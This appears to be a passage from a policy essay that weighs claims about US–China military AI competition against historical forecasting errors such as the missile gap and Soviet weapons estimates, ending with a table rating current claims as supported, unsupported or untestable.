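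Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time. Wang Li wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", but Wang worked for the state-owned CETC, which would profit from that effort. Chinese writers can therefore exaggerate the American threat for much the same reasons that Americans exaggerate the Chinese one, so their admissions of weakness are not neutral evidence.

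A few disagreed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued that reforms built on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. But people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and the study could not include secret documents. It also ends in 2022, before most current language models were released.

### How fears feed each other

A country that overestimates its rival's forces may build more to keep up, and the rival may then build more in response. Suppose two countries each have 100 drones and want only to match the other, but each overestimates the other's force by 20%. The first sees 120 drones and builds up to 120. The second sees these as 144 and builds up to that. After six turns the second country has almost 300 drones, although neither wanted to be ahead. Real governments run out of money or correct their estimates, so the growth would eventually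 slow.

AI shows signs of such a spiral. The Pentagon launched the Third Offset because it worried about Chinese and Russian numbers. Chinese strategists saw it as a threat, and in 2017 Beijing published a national AI plan that resembled American documents from the year before. American alarm about Chinese AI then contributed to the chip restrictions of 2022. The Decoder reports that the CSET researchers describe a "cycle of iterative technological change" in which the two countries push each other on.

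This sequence doesn't prove that fear was the main cause. China had AI programmes before 2016 and wanted the technology for its economy anyway. The Lancaster study mainly warns that a government afraid of losing may shorten tests and field weapons it does not yet understand. If one country seems to gain from this, others will probably copy it.

### When governments underestimated a rival

The opposite mistake, underestimating rivals, has also been common. American analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In July 2009 Robert Gates, then the US defense secretary, said China was projected to have no latest-generation stealth fighters by 2020. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew 18 months later and was in service by 2017.

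In 2021 China tested a hypersonic weapon that surprised American intelligence officials, according to Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*. Chaillan, the former official, used the occasion to warn about AI. The test showed that outsiders can miss a secret programme, but it was not evidence of how quickly the PLA adopts software.

Penkovskiy, who exposed Khrushchev's bluff during the missile gap, also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because one party directed the entire economy. By about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. American forecasts from the mid-1960s had been too low, perhaps partly because the earlier ones had been so embarrassingly high. The centralized system started slowly but did catch up in numbers, as Evangelista's account of Soviet weapons would suggest.

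Iran gave a more recent warning in 2026, when in 39 days of war it launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. These figures come from *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), in which Scharre argues that the United States will not hold a lasting lead in drones or AI.

Scharre has good evidence on drones. Cheap drones need no special technology, and Ukraine makes about four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Defending against them is expensive, since a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and the Iranian drone it shoots down costs $35,000 or less.

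Scharre's argument about AI rests on how quickly models spread. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, and anyone can download open models, which in late 2025 were only about three months behind the best. Scharre therefore expects China's military to have access to equally capable models within a few months, and thinks the side that adopts them better will gain most. He cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that opponents' technology differed by less than three years on average and that methods usually mattered more than equipment.

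However, access to a model is only the start of adoption, and Scharre does not claim that the PLA fields AI faster. He describes the two countries' AI as essentially at technological parity, but argues that computing power will determine a country's AI strength. If he is right about computing power, similar models make China look stronger than it is. He thinks export controls and limits on copying might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, which would help only if the Pentagon used the time.

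The contents of Foreign Affairs' *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026) list a nearly opposite argument in the same issue, retired admiral Dennis Blair's "The Mirage of China's Military Edge", whose subtitle describes panic as misguided and counterproductive. Blair thinks China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. A reply in War on the Rocks grants that such arguments have some validity but warns against relying on them when the stakes are so high. The disagreement is partly the planning problem described earlier, because Blair is estimating what will probably happen, while his critics care more about the consequences of being wrong.

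### Which current claims hold up

Blair and Scharre can both be right because they write about different things. Three analysts who debated the military balance for Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* disagreed on much but broadly agreed that it should be judged field by field. They also agreed that the United States keeps a significant lead in undersea warfare and that China has gained a lot elsewhere. Claims about AI should also be judged field by field.

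| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best public Chinese models are months, not years, behind American ones | Supported | Comparisons of released models |
| The PLA is experimenting widely with AI | Supported | Thousands of requests and contracts |
| The United States has been slow to field cheap drones in large numbers | Supported | Replicator's results and Army purchases |
| China has already won the AI race | Unsupported | American models and computing power still lead |
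| The PLA fields AI in three to six months | Unsupported | The figure is a supplier's deadline |
| China fields new weapons five to six times faster | Unsupported | Dated programmes show a much smaller gap |
| More PLA units than American units use AI routinely | Untestable | China publishes no count of users |
| The PLA's AI would work well in a major war | Untestable | The PLA has not used it in one |
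| China will lead the world in AI by 2030 or later | Not yet testable | The date has not arrived |

A claim is "unsupported" if the public evidence does not justify it, though new evidence still could. The untestable claims will be harder to settle than the missile gap was. Satellites could eventually photograph every place where a large missile might stand, but they cannot show how many officers use a planning program or whether they trust it. To learn that, outsiders would need training records, accounts from users or captured equipment.

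Officials sometimes answer that secret evidence supports their claims, and it may. But the missile forecasters had secret evidence too. Roland Inlow, who ran much of the CIA's research on Soviet missiles, concluded in 1961 that after three years of urgent collection, the evidence on production, deployment and training "really hadn't been much".
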